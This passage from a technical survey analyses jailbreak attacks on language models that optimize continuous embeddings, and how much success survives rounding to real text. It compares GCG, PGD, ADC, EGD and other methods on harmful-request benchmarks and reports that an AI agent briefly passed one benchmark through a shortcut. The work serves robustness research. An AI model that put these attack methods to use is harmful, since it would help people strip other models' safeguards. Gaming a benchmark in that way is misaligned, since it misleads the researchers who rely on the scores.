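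R2D2 was much more vulnerable than even the 26.5 percent figure suggests. In the same table, TAP, an attack in which a second language model writes ordinary-looking prompts, succeeded on 76.5 percent of requests. Working discrete prompts therefore existed for most requests, and neither GCG nor ADC+ found them. These prompts may have been longer than the 20 tokens that ADC could change, so they don't show that a good short suffix existed. But someone who judged R2D2 by GCG alone would have concluded that it was almost perfectly robust. *Claudini* (2026), an automated search for attack algorithms, has since found one that builds on ADC.

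### Penalties and multiplicative updates

Chacko and colleagues went back to free vectors and a single rounding at the end, but added a penalty to the loss. Their regularized relaxation minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(z) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_{i=1}^{L} \lVert z_i - \bar e \rVert^2,$$

where $z_i$ is the vector at position $i$, $\bar e$ is the average of all token embeddings and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Most token embeddings lie fairly close to this average, so the penalty keeps the vectors in the region where tokens are. In practice, Chacko and colleagues use weight decay, which shrinks the vectors toward zero. This has nearly the same effect, because the average embedding is itself close to zero.

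The penalty pulls every vector toward the average rather than toward any particular token. If it overrode the loss, every vector would end up at the average, and rounding would put the same token at every position. At moderate strength, it prevents the very long vectors that optimization tends to produce without it, but it doesn't ensure that the resulting vectors are close enough to real tokens.

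Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent*, returned to mixtures and changed how the weights move. Exponentiated gradient descent (EGD) multiplies each weight by a factor that depends on its gradient $g_j$, then rescales:

$$p_j \leftarrow \frac{p_j\, e^{-\eta g_j}}{\sum_v p_v\, e^{-\eta g_v}}.$$

EGD's updates keep the weights positive and summing to 1, so it needs no projection onto the simplex. With a step size of $\eta = 0.5$ and gradients of $1$, $-1$ and $0$, the weights $(0.4, 0.35, 0.25)$ become about $(0.23, 0.54, 0.23)$, so the second token now has the largest weight instead of the first. Like PGD, EGD rounds at every step and keeps the best result.

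EGD is the only one of these schemes with a convergence theorem. If the gradient of the loss is Lipschitz and the steps are small enough, EGD converges to a critical point of the relaxed problem, roughly a mixture from which no small change lowers the loss. This mixture may be far from the best one and from any token. For example, with the two-token loss $Mx^2$, the theorem allows EGD to converge to the equal mixture, which has a loss of 0 but rounds to a token with a loss of $M$. Biswas and colleagues state that the theorem doesn't cover models with ReLU units or the version of EGD in their experiments, which uses the Adam optimizer.

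Biswas and colleagues add two terms to the loss to push the weights toward single tokens. The first is, up to a constant, the negative logarithm of the largest weight at each position, so minimizing it concentrates the weights. The second subtracts the entropy, which favors more spread-out mixtures because the attack minimizes the loss, and so partly counteracts the first. Biswas and colleagues still found that the average largest weight rose considerably when they used both terms.

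The two papers come from overlapping teams at Florida State University and use the same 200 harmful requests. The table shows how often two judge models both considered the answer harmful, with one of them giving a high score:

| Model | GCG | PGD | Free vectors, then nearest tokens | EGD | Regularized relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 10.0% | 7.0% | 5.0% | 14.5% | 31.5% |
| Vicuna | 21.0% | 18.5% | 14.0% | 25.5% | 48.0% |
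| Falcon | 45.5% | 19.0% | 13.0% | 47.0% | 45.5% |
| Mistral | 45.0% | 38.5% | 24.5% | 54.5% | 60.5% |
| MPT | 42.0% | 22.5% | 17.0% | 39.0% | 42.0% |

Regularized relaxation did better than EGD on four of the five models, although it rounds only once and EGD tests every step. Frequent rounding makes an attack less likely to miss a good prompt along the way, but this evidently matters less than where the search goes.

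The penalty explains only part of the result. In a separate test with a different penalty strength, Chacko and colleagues turned the penalty off, and the success rate fell from 34.5 to 26.5 percent on Llama-2 and from 36.0 to 17.5 percent on Vicuna. The Llama-2 rate without the penalty was still far above the 5 percent for ordinary free vectors, so most of the improvement on that model must come from other changes, such as the added noise, the limits on gradient size or the changing step size.

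These numbers also aren't comparable with those in other papers. GCG succeeds on 21 percent of requests to Vicuna in these tests and on 99.4 percent in the tests by Hu and colleagues, who used different requests, a different judge and a longer search. PGD's 18.5 percent comes from a reimplementation, because Geisler and colleagues had not released their code.

### Retokenization as a second rounding

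All these attacks produce tokens, but a chat user sends text, which the tokenizer may split differently. Guo and colleagues give the example of an attack that uses the tokens "jui" and "cy", which together spell "juicy". The tokenizer splits that word into "juic" and "y", so the model receives different embeddings at both positions.

Retokenization is thus a second rounding. The first replaces vectors with tokens, and the second replaces those tokens with the ones that the tokenizer would choose for the same text:

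$$x \;\to\; \text{encode}(\text{decode}(x)).$$

The second rounding doesn't depend on the loss or on distances between embeddings, so a guarantee for the first rounding, such as the one from entry-wise concavity, doesn't carry over to the result of the second. The second rounding can also change the number of tokens, which shifts the positions of everything after them.

How often this happens depends on the text. Guo and colleagues found that about 2 percent of tokens changed, and that the altered texts still fooled the classifier. If changes were independent, a rate of 2 percent would still alter at least one token in about a third of 20-token suffixes. Their attack rewards fluent text, which tokenizers split in predictable ways. Jailbreak suffixes often consist of word fragments that rarely occur together, so they probably change more often. A suffix that depends on an exact combination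 of tokens may also be more easily broken by such changes than a misleading news story. The attack by Chen and colleagues, for instance, lost most of its success when they stopped checking for consistent tokens.

Attackers can deal with prompts that change under retokenization in several ways. Guo and colleagues suggest drawing new samples until retokenization leaves one unchanged, and they computed all their reported accuracies on the retokenized text. GCG discards candidates that retokenization would change, unless it would change all of them. The later version of PGD includes retokenization in the rounding step. It takes the tokens with the largest weights, converts them to text, and tokenizes the text again before computing the loss. The best prompt it saves has therefore been scored after retokenization, although the tokenizer can still merge characters where the suffix meets the text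 around it.

The published pseudocode for ADC, regularized relaxation and EGD ends with the first rounding. If an evaluation then passes those token IDs directly to the model, the successes it counts may include some that nobody could reproduce by typing. Those successes would show that $v_D$ is low over all token sequences, but not that a chat user can jailbreak the model.

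## Whether a real prompt lies behind a successful vector

When a vector jailbreaks a model and its rounded version fails, some other text might still do what the vector did. That text could put the model into exactly the same internal state as the vector, or a nearby one, or it could just produce the same answer. A jailbreak requires only the same answer, which limits what we can conclude from a recent proof that prompts almost never reproduce certain internal states.

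### States that no prompt produces

In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) asked whether any ordinary prompt could produce the activations that result from steering. Activation steering adds a fixed vector to a layer's activations at every position of the text. A common way to get this vector is to subtract the average activations over harmless requests from the average over harmful ones. Subtracting such a vector from the activations makes many chat models answer requests they would otherwise refuse.

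Almost certainly, no real prompt can exactly reproduce a steered activation. A model with a limited context length accepts only finitely many prompts, so only finitely many activation vectors can occur naturally at a given layer. They are isolated points in a continuous space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Steering shifts one of these points by some vector, and a real prompt could produce the result only if it landed exactly on another of them.

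The proof treats the match as an equation in the model's parameters $\Theta$. If $\tilde r(\Theta)$ is the steered activation and $r'(\Theta)$ is the activation that a candidate prompt produces without steering, the two match when

$$g(\Theta) = \lVert r'(\Theta) - \tilde r(\Theta) \rVert^2 = 0.$$

The function $g$ is real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals its Taylor series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that randomly drawn parameters fall in with probability zero. Finding one parameter setting where the activations differ, however artificial, rules out the first case. Mishra and colleagues construct such settings by hand, for example by zeroing most of the network so that the activation depends only on the token's position. The probability of a match is therefore zero for each candidate prompt, and so is the sum of these probabilities over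 all candidate prompts.

The theorem requires a smooth activation function such as GELU, so it does not cover ReLU, which has a kink at zero. It also assumes that the parameters were initialized randomly and trained for a finite number of gradient steps. For steering vectors computed as a difference of averages, the prompts used to compute the averages must vary in length and wording. An attacker could choose a steering vector that makes the activations match those of some prompt at one position, but a further theorem shows that they then almost surely differ at the next position.

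Computers store activations with finite precision, and Mishra and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't cover the effects of quantization. An activation vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each has 65,536 bits, while a token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most $\log_2 128{,}000$, or about 17 bits. There are more prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible activation vectors, so some of those prompts must produce the same vector. This doesn't make it likely that some prompt produces a particular steered activation.

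Mishra and colleagues tried to recover prompts from activations in three chat models with about a billion parameters or fewer. Their algorithm tests every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose activation matches, and moves to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token for every prompt and model. This search covers only prompts of the original length. When the researchers accepted the closest token at each position instead of an exact match, they usually got the original prompt back word for word, and the models responded to it as they would without steering.

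### The same behavior from a different state

Mishra and colleagues also tried to imitate steering with many-shot prompts, which show the model a series of harmful requests with compliant answers before the real request. With 32 or 64 examples, Llama-3.2-1B often stopped refusing. But as they added examples, its activations moved farther from the steered ones. The prompt whose activations were closest to the steered ones had no examples, and the model refused it.

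An even clearer case is a test in which the prompt contained the steered answer and an instruction to copy it. Llama-3.2-1B reproduced the text verbatim, but its activations still didn't match the steered ones. This shows that identical output doesn't require identical activations, although the prompt isn't a useful jailbreak because the user already has the answer.

The theorem therefore doesn't justify the paper's strongest wording, that "steered model behavior is not exhibited by any real prompt". Although no prompt reproduces the steered activations exactly, one may well produce the same behavior. Mishra and colleagues note that text jailbreaks can succeed by other means than steering does, and they leave for future work whether some prompts come close to steered activations.

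Success with steering doesn't imply success with text. One study compared steering with a text attack that forces the model's answer to begin with the word "Here", using a list of refusal phrases to judge success. On Llama-3-8B, the text attack raised the success rate from 3.8 to 92.8 percent, and steering reached 99.0 percent. On a version of the model trained to resist perturbed activations, the text attack never worked, but steering still succeeded 91.0 percent of the time. Other text attacks might have broken this version, so the result doesn't show that it was safe from text. It does show that steering can remain almost as successful when a text attack stops working.

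### From activations to input vectors

Mishra and colleagues say explicitly that their claim doesn't extend to soft tokens. A similar claim is trivially true at the input, since a vector picked at random almost surely matches no token. The same reasoning suggests that a random vector would almost never produce exactly the same activations in later layers as a real prompt. But an attacker doesn't pick vectors at random, and every real prompt is also a relaxed prompt.

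We can't infer a vector's loss from whether a real prompt matches it exactly. Suppose a discrete prompt jailbreaks a model, and we move one of its embeddings by a millionth of its length. The new vector matches no token, and almost certainly no prompt produces the same activations. Yet the loss has barely changed, and the original prompt still works. Every successful discrete prompt is surrounded by successful relaxed prompts of this kind. Vectors far from any useful text have no exact counterpart either, so we can't use the lack of one to tell whether a working prompt is nearby.

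Finding a prompt with a nearby state would be more informative if the model's behavior changed slowly enough with its state. But the proven limits on a transformer's rate of change are far too weak to guarantee this, and in the steering experiments the nearest prompt was usually the one the model refused.

### Working vectors beside unrelated text

The input space has a similar problem. Each token has a region of infinitely many vectors that are closer to its embedding than to any other token's, and rounding turns them all into that token. We can therefore tell from the rounded text which region each vector was in, but the model may respond quite differently to different vectors in the same region.

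Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, tested how far this can go. They optimized vectors that made GPT-2 Large, a language model with 774 million parameters, perform a classification task, and at the same time pulled the vectors toward a text of their choice. For a text with $L$ token embeddings $e_i$, they minimized

$$\ell(z) + \frac{\gamma}{L} \sum_{i=1}^{L} \lVert z_i - e_i \rVert^2,$$

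where $\ell$ is the loss on the task and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the pull. They used 62 texts, of which 32 were instructions for different tasks and 30 were random sentences from a large corpus. To get text back from the vectors, they took the token whose embedding had the largest dot product with each vector. The table gives averages over all the texts, with overlap measured as an F1 score over words:

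| Task | Accuracy without the pull | Accuracy with the pull | Overlap with the chosen text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews, two classes | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Movie reviews, five classes | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Type of answer wanted | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

An overlap of 94 percent with the chosen text usually means that one word is wrong. Vectors that classify movie reviews well can round to the instructions for another task or to a random sentence, and lose only about a percentage point of accuracy or less. The effect was stronger in larger models and with longer texts. Khashabi and colleagues found it hard to keep the accuracy and still get the chosen text with only four tokens, and the overlap there stayed below 60 percent.

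These results weaken an assumption behind several rounding schemes, that a vector close to real tokens will probably still work after rounding. Good vectors lay close to texts unrelated to the task, so closeness to a text is poor evidence that the text will work. A successful vector that rounds to nonsense is also poor evidence that no real prompt would work. The movie review task is easy to describe in plain words, whatever text a particular vector rounds to.

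The attack by Li and colleagues is another case of waywardness, since it alters the embeddings of a harmful request without changing its nearest tokens. They minimize the loss on a compliant opening plus a penalty on the squared distance from the original embeddings, so the chosen text is the request itself. On HarmBench, a second set of harmful requests, the attack succeeded on 38 to 50 percent of requests, depending on the model, and rounding again returned every request unchanged. Waywardness should be easier to achieve in this attack, because Li and colleagues optimize new vectors for each request, while Khashabi and colleagues needed vectors that worked for a whole dataset.

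A successful vector that reads back as the plain request counts as wayward only if the model refuses that request, and at least two of the models probably refused most of them. Li and colleagues also ran BEAST, which keeps the request and adds tokens found by a text search. On their first set of requests, BEAST succeeded on only 4.6 percent for Qwen3 and 5.6 percent for Llama-2, compared with 72.7 and 71.7 percent for the altered embeddings. If the plain requests had often worked, BEAST would probably have scored higher. So for most requests, the only text we can read off the successful vectors probably fails. That doesn't show whether rewording the request or adding a suffix would succeed.

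### How much one vector can hold

Vectors can also carry far more information than tokens. At 17 bits per token, a 20-token suffix carries at most about 340 bits. A single vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold 65,536 bits, although a model may not be able to use them all.

*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) measured how much information a model can use from a single input vector. The researchers froze Llama-3.1-8B, placed one trainable vector before a passage from a book, and optimized the vector until the model predicted the passage. This worked for passages of 1,568 tokens. The result was the same for fan fiction published after the model's release, so the model hadn't simply memorized the texts. For random sequences of words, the limit was 792 tokens, and the vector reduced the model's total loss by an average of 4,541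 bits. That is about 7 percent of the vector's nominal capacity, but 13 times the information a 20-token suffix can hold.

A counting argument shows that short prompts can't match this. Suppose the target output is 100 words long, with each word drawn at random from a list of 100,000. There are $10^{500}$ such targets but only about $10^{102}$ suffixes of 20 tokens. After any given suffix, the probabilities of all complete outputs add up to at most 1, so

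$$\sum_y \max_{x \in D} p(y \mid x) \;\le\; \sum_{x \in D} \sum_y p(y \mid x) \;\le\; |D| \approx 10^{102}.$$

The best suffix for each target gives it a probability that averages at most $10^{-398}$ over the targets. The lowest discrete loss $v_D$ is therefore above 900 for all but one in a million targets. But a single vector can make the model predict nearly every token of such a text correctly, so the integrality gap must be very large for almost all of these targets.

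The gap may still be small for jailbreaks. The usual target is an opening of ten or so tokens, and there are far fewer possible openings of that length than 20-token suffixes, so the counting argument gives no bound. Text can also elicit what a model learned during training. A request to recite a famous poem is a few words long, but it can lower the loss on the poem by far more bits than the request contains. A harmful answer that the model learned during training is more like the poem than like the random words.

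In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment behind the 1,568-token result. Kuratov and colleagues had required 99 percent of the tokens to be right, and had given the model the correct preceding text before each prediction. Under these conditions, the model in the repeat experiment predicted 99.96 percent of the tokens correctly, but average accuracy fell to 40 percent when it had to continue from its own output. In related tests, the errors were concentrated in the first two tokens, and a wrong start made everything after it go wrong too.

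They then changed the method to add the target tokens one at a time, each only after the model had reproduced all the previous ones without error. This way, a single vector made Llama-3.1-8B generate an average of 1,438 tokens exactly and unaided. The large capacity is therefore real, even though many of the original vectors couldn't reproduce their texts without help.

Tarasov and colleagues also asked how the vectors do this. In the middle layers, the trained vector drew 20 to 60 percent of the model's attention. When they placed it in front of ordinary multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell, even though the model could also read the text that the vector encoded. When the model had to write out its answers, its performance collapsed almost completely. Blocking the vector's interactions in the early layers restored the lost ability, but blocking them in the later layers, where it drew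 the most attention, had little effect. They conclude that the vector steers the model through one particular output in a brittle way, without encoding a meaning that the model can use for anything else.

If that is right, a crammed vector may not correspond to any sentence. Kuratov and colleagues trained several vectors for each text from different random starting points and found them scattered across the space. The model made errors at points on the straight line between two of these vectors. The tokens nearest to such a vector depend at least partly on where the optimization started.

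### Whether the vector supplies the answer

A vector with this much capacity could store the complete harmful answer it was optimized to produce. The attack would then provide no evidence about what the model had learned or would disclose, just as Kuratov and colleagues' random words provide no evidence about what Llama had learned. To help rule this out, the attacker can choose a target that omits the information they want and test the same vector on requests that weren't used to optimize it.

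Schwinn and colleagues did both with a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. They wrote 55 questions about the books and optimized vectors toward openings in which the model agreed to answer but didn't give the answer. The original Llama 2 answered 34.5 percent of the questions correctly and the unlearned model 3.6 percent. With a single vector optimized for all the questions, the unlearned model reached 30.9 percent. When they optimized on a quarter of the questions and tested on the rest, it still reached 28.6 percent. A vector can't contain the answers to questions it was never optimized on, so the knowledge must have come from the model.

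Giving the attack more freedom made it worse. The model answered 25.5 percent of questions correctly when each question had separate vectors, and 20 percent when each had 20 vectors. Schwinn and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since the extra freedom helps force the agreeable opening but doesn't help the model recall the answer.

The recovery is less impressive than it looks from these numbers. As in their jailbreak tests, one success in 20 attempts was enough, while the original model had only one attempt. Schwinn and colleagues also sampled 100 answers to each plain question at a high temperature, without any vector, and found the right answer for 27.8 percent of the questions. In this case, someone willing to sample many answers could expose the same weakness with real text and had little need for the vectors.

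Another of their experiments is harder to interpret. They optimized a vector to help Llama-3-8B continue sentences from the first Harry Potter book, using 527 pairs of sentences, and tested it on 100 others. A score for word overlap with the true continuation rose from 0.11 to 0.22, which they take as evidence that the vector extracts training data. But the targets here were actual sentences from the book, so the vector could have encoded the characters' names and the prose style. That would raise the overlap on new sentences even if the model had never memorized them.

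Schwinn and colleagues optimized shared jailbreak vectors on half of a set of harmful requests and tested them on the other half. The vectors succeeded on 91.6 percent of the new requests for Llama 2, and on 96 and 98 percent for two models with the circuit breaker defense. They couldn't have held answers to the new requests, so they mainly switched off the models' refusals. The models already had the harmful abilities, but this doesn't show that a text prompt could switch off the refusals in the same way.

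One way to limit what a vector can supply is to let the attacker change only part of it. Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, did this when testing a defense that trains a model to represent harmful instructions as it represents harmless ones. They varied the attacker's control from 1/32 of the embedding dimensions to all of them. With full control, the attack succeeded 95.3 percent of the time on the standard Gemma 2 9B and 49.2 percent on the defended version. The new defense did better against full control than the undefended model and the rival defenses they tested did against control of 1/32 of the dimensions.

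Even 1/32 of the embedding dimensions can hold much more information than a token. Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 dimensions, so this attacker controls 112 numbers per position, or 1,792 bits at 16 bits each. A token from Gemma's vocabulary carries 18 bits. If the model can use only 7 percent of the attacker's bits, as Llama-3.1-8B did with random words, the attacker still has about seven times as many as a token carries. Easley and Farquhar also optimize for output that resembles a target harmful response, and the vectors can supply more of that response when the target includes more of it.

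Easley and Farquhar intend the embedding attack as an upper bound on what attackers can do with text, partly because it controls many more bits. But it is an upper bound only if the set of vectors contains the real prompts and the search finds the best vector in that set. If the attacker controls 112 dimensions of a token's embedding and the rest stay fixed, almost every other token is out of reach, because its embedding differs in the fixed dimensions too. This restricted attack controls more bits than a text attack but can't reproduce one, so its failure wouldn't show that text attacks would fail.

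Schwinn and colleagues also found an indirect way to get from a successful vector to working text. They used a shared vector to switch off Llama 2's refusals, then asked the model to write jailbreak prompts for requests that the vector hadn't been optimized on. It wrote 200 prompts per request, and this attack had a success rate of 43.6 percent. Without the vector, Llama 2 generally declined to write such prompts, and the success rate was zero. Real prompts therefore existed for many of these requests, although rounding the vectors to the nearest tokens hadn't produced effective ones. The vector made the model willing to write the prompts, but any capable model without refusal training might have written prompts that worked just as well.

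## What comparisons of relaxed and real attacks have measured

Researchers have run several attacks with continuous vectors, rounded the results to real text and compared how well the attacks worked before and after. Rounding usually makes an attack much weaker, but this drop is not the same as the integrality gap, because it also includes the rounding loss and is smaller when the search among the vectors is poor. How much we can learn about the gap from an experiment therefore depends on what else the researchers measured.

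### One vector and its nearest token

*One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* describes an attack that keeps a reasoning model thinking until it reaches its output limit. The researchers optimized a single vector, placed before a math problem, to make the model write "Wait" or "But" at the end of a reasoning step when it might otherwise have moved on to the answer. They counted an attack as successful if the output reached 4,000 tokens. On 50 grade-school problems, R1-Llama, a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, reached that limit 2 percent of the time without the vector and 100 percent of the time with it.

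The researchers measured the attack's loss on ten test samples instead of this success rate. Judging by that loss, rounding to the nearest token undid the optimization, and using other measures of distance didn't help. When they rounded every 300 steps during the optimization, the loss jumped each time and the jumps didn't get smaller, even with ten vectors instead of one. They also rounded points along the straight line between two working vectors, and the loss was high after rounding each one.

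All these tests picked tokens by their distance from a vector, so they may have missed a better one. But with one position, the only discrete prompts are the tokens in the vocabulary, about 128,000 for models based on Llama 3, so the problem was small enough to solve exactly. Trying every token on one sample would take about as many runs as a typical discrete attack, and the lowest loss would be $v_D$ for that sample. If any token had worked, the failure would have been due entirely to the rounding method; otherwise, the gap would have been real, at least for one-token prompts.

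The vector may also have been far from every token embedding. The optimizer's settings let each coordinate move by up to about 1 during a run, whereas the coordinates of the model's token embeddings have a standard deviation of about 0.02. The optimization still converged when the researchers added noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. A vector that tolerates so much noise is probably much longer than a normal token embedding, which would make its nearest token nearly arbitrary.

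The paper also reports success rates of 100 percent for a text trigger on four models. The researchers achieved this by overwriting the embedding of a rare token, made of exclamation marks, with the optimized vector, rather than by rounding the vector. This adds a new prompt to the discrete set, and the token works as a trigger only in the altered model.

### Scores for mathematical reasoning

*Reward Under Attack* compares vectors and tokens as attacks on process reward models, which score the steps of a solution to a math problem. The attacks are meant to raise the scores of flawed solutions. On Skywork-1.5B, the smallest of the three models tested, a single free vector raised the average score substantially, while a single token raised it only from 0.237 to 0.289.

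The token, however, comes from a separate run rather than from rounding the vector. That run optimizes a mixture of tokens while a growing entropy penalty pushes it toward a single one. The difference between the two results therefore combines the gap between relaxed and real attacks with any loss from the second search missing a better token. Here too, trying every token in the vocabulary would have separated the two.

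The attack on this model became much stronger with more tokens, with the score reaching 0.576 with 50 tokens and 0.954 with 100. The same 100 tokens also raised the average score of eight solutions that the optimizer hadn't seen from 0.305 to 0.924. Since the score estimates a probability, it can't exceed 1, so vectors could raise that average by at most another 0.076.

This bound doesn't require a relaxed attack, and it is useful whenever a discrete attack comes close to the best possible value. For jailbreaks, if a discrete prompt reaches a token-forcing loss of 0.05, the gap is at most 0.05, because no relaxed prompt can have a loss below 0. If the discrete attack fails, the gap may still be small.

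The results for the other two models are harder to interpret. On Skywork-7B, the score started at 0.287 and was 0.222 with one token, 0.352 with 50 and 0.346 with 100. On the Qwen model, the score fell from 0.658 to 0.355 with one token and to 0.437 with 100. *Reward Under Attack* concludes that the Qwen model resists optimization entirely, and suggests that this is because the model scores a solution by its lowest-scoring step, so raising one step's score can lower another's. This may be right, but the optimizer was supposed to raise the score and ended below its starting point. That result shows the model is robust only if no better tokens exist, which a single run on eight solutions can't establish.

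### Domain names that still work after rounding

Rounding reduced attack success much less in *Towards Robust Domain Generation Algorithm Classification* (Drichel, Meyer and Meyer, 2024). Some malware generates long lists of domain names and tries them one by one until it reaches one that its operators have registered. Network defenders can detect infected computers with a classifier that recognizes such names. Drichel and colleagues altered the names so that a neural network would classify them as harmless. Before rounding, all five of their gradient attacks on the embeddings succeeded on 98 to 100 percent of names. After rounding with the best scheme for each attack, four still succeeded on 100 percent and the fifth on 98 percent.

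Drichel and colleagues had at least as many possible inputs to search. A name can have up to 63 characters, each a letter, a digit or a hyphen. There are nearly $10^{99}$ names of the full length alone, compared with about $10^{90}$ suffixes of 20 tokens. The difference is that more of their inputs work. HotFlip, which uses gradients to choose character swaps, fooled the classifier on 94 percent of names by changing one character. Replacing about half of the characters, chosen at random, with hyphens worked 99.9 percent of the time.

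Attacks succeed this often partly because the task is easy. The classifier has only two possible answers, and the attacker needs the wrong one and can change the whole name to get it, because nobody has to read the name. A jailbreak suffix, by contrast, has to make the model give one particular kind of answer to a request that the attacker can't change. If almost any altered name fools the classifier, a rounding scheme can choose characters badly and still succeed.

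The best rounding schemes also included a search. They replaced each vector with the nearest character, did this for every name length from 7 to 63, ran the classifier on all 57 names and kept the most successful. The attack that reached 98 percent looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier, so its vectors stay close to the original characters. When Drichel and colleagues let the vectors determine the length, rounding changed less than one character per name on average, and with two of the three distance measures the attack succeeded on only about 9 and 12 percent of names. Trying all the lengths raised the success rate to between 89 and 98 percent, depending on the distance measure.

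In this case, most of the attack's success came from the change in length, and the vectors contributed little. The vectors past the end of a name often rounded to the letter "i", because its embedding was closest to that of the padding character in most of the trained copies. Drichel and colleagues found that adding i's to the front of a name until it was 48 characters long fooled the classifier 96 percent of the time. A high success rate after rounding therefore doesn't always mean that rounding preserved the attack found by gradient descent.

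The results are more informative for classifiers that Drichel and colleagues trained to resist attacks. They used altered names, adversarial vectors or both as training examples. The table shows the success rate of one gradient attack, with rounding to the nearest character by ordinary distance, on one of five trained copies of each classifier:

| Training examples | Before rounding | After rounding, one length | After rounding, best of 57 lengths |
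|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 96% | 61% | 94% |
| Vectors | 23% | 31% | 88% |
| Both | 100% | 29% | 59% |

For the classifier trained on vectors, the attack worked better after rounding. The rounded name's embeddings are also vectors, so the relaxed attack could have used them if its limit on the size of changes was loose enough. So for at least 65 percent of names, gradient descent missed vectors that would have succeeded. In terms of the decomposition, the search error was larger than the gap and the rounding loss together. Someone who saw only the 23 percent might have concluded that the classifier resists most vectors, and therefore most names.

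For the classifier trained on both, the success rate fell from 100 to 29 percent after rounding. HotFlip, a strong search among real names, fooled the same classifier on 96 percent of names, so working real names existed for at least that share. The gap between the relaxed attack and the best real one therefore accounts for at most 4 of the 71 percentage points lost, and rounding accounts for the other 67 or more. These two causes can be separated only because Drichel and colleagues also ran a strong search among real names.

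### Problems with a known solution

A researcher can also build tests for which a working prompt is known to exist, so that any failure must come from the optimizer. Carlini and colleagues (2023) did this in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, and the optimizers they tried often failed to find a working prompt. Without the known prompt, these failures would have looked like robustness, and if a relaxed attack had succeeded on the same tests, the model would have seemed more robust to real tokens than to relaxed inputs.

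The random-target benchmark in *Claudini* also has known solutions, and it covers many more methods. Each optimizer searched for 15 tokens that would make the model produce a target of ten random tokens. The prompt contained only those 15 tokens and the model's usual formatting. Fifteen tokens can hold the target and five more, such as an instruction to repeat it, so good prompts should exist. The counting argument that rules out short prompts for long random texts doesn't apply, because the prompt is longer than the target.

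The researchers gave 33 published methods the same budget of $10^{17}$ arithmetic operations per attack. They then let AI agents write new methods and test them. Two methods by Claude Opus 4.6, called v53 and v82, tied for the lowest average loss. Both build on ADC, the attack that gradually reduces the number of tokens in each mixture. The table shows the average loss of the resulting discrete prompts on targets that the agents hadn't seen:

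| Attack | Qwen 2.5 | Llama 2 | Gemma | Gemma 2 | Llama 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 7.62 | 4.15 | 5.04 | 1.78 | 3.55 | 4.43 |
| PGD | 7.12 | 3.54 | 6.04 | 1.88 | 3.64 | 4.44 |
| ADC | 8.62 | 6.63 | 4.25 | 0.27 | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| ADC, tuned on Qwen | 5.24 | 10.89 | 7.02 | 1.27 | 5.74 | 6.03 |
| v53 | 0.72 | 4.17 | 3.30 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 1.85 |
| v82 | 0.27 | 4.49 | 2.33 | 1.41 | 0.77 | 1.85 |

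The paper defines the loss as a sum over the ten target tokens, but these numbers are probably averages per token. A model that assigned equal probability to 32,000 tokens would have a total loss of 104 on a ten-token target, far above the 17.77 averaged by the worst method in the benchmark. If the numbers are averages, a loss of 4.43 corresponds to a probability of about 1 percent for a typical target token, and 1.85 to about 16 percent.

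GCG, which searches among real tokens, did almost exactly as well on average as PGD and ADC, which optimize mixtures of tokens. The new methods still optimize mixtures. The method v82 mainly changes how the losses of parallel runs are combined, how gradients are scaled inside the model, and the settings. The models, the vocabulary and the set of possible mixtures stayed the same, so the integrality gap did too. ADC's loss of 8.62 on Qwen is therefore very weak evidence about the size of the gap, since a better search among the same mixtures reached a loss of 0.27.

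The new methods were not better on every model. On Llama-2, both did slightly worse than GCG and clearly worse than PGD, although the agent had used this model while developing them. On Gemma 2, the original ADC had the lowest loss of any method. Tuning ADC's settings on Qwen lowered the loss on Qwen but raised it on every other model. A relaxed attack's performance on one model is therefore a poor predictor of its performance on another.

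Regularized relaxation had the highest success rate on several models in its own jailbreak tests, but the second-highest average loss in this benchmark, 16.48. *Claudini* warns that a method that does badly here isn't necessarily weak in general. The benchmark requires the model to produce exact random tokens, while a judge can accept many different answers to a harmful request. A method that rounds only once may do well when many prompts work but fail completely when few do.

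An agent using GPT-5.5 reached an even lower loss with a shortcut. The prompt was longer than the target, so the agent started the search from a prompt that already contained the target. On Qwen, this gave an average loss of 0.04 on unseen targets. The researchers told the agent to stop using the shortcut and left it out of their main comparison, because it solves the benchmark without a better optimizer.

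This is still the benchmark's most useful result for the integrality gap. If the best discrete prompts have an average loss of at most 0.04, the average gap is also at most 0.04. PGD's rounded prompts had a loss of 7.12 on the same model, almost all of it rounding loss. If PGD's relaxed loss was close to zero, comparing the loss before and after rounding would have suggested a gap of about 7, more than 100 times the true value.

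The gap may be larger for jailbreaks than for random targets. Copying is an easy way to produce a random target, because most language models readily repeat text. A model with refusal training may refuse to repeat the opening of a harmful answer, or repeat it and then stop. A small gap on random targets shows that a large drop after rounding can be misleading, but not that the gap is small for every target.

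### Changing only the search

The attack by Chen and colleagues searches only among real tokens, so a relaxation gap can't directly explain its failures. Their ablations changed one part of the attack at a time, always against Llama-3-8B and its filter for unnatural text. The reference version, which starts each search from the suffix it found for the previous request, succeeded on 88 percent of requests. The success rate fell to 36 percent when every search started from the same fixed suffix, and to 8 percent when the attack optimized against the model without taking the filter into account. Neither change affected the set of possible prompts, so the working prompts still existed and the search missed them.

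The drop to 9.3 percent without token consistency comes from retokenization, so a better search among the same tokens wouldn't fix it. This drop is a form of rounding loss, even though the attack never used a continuous prompt.

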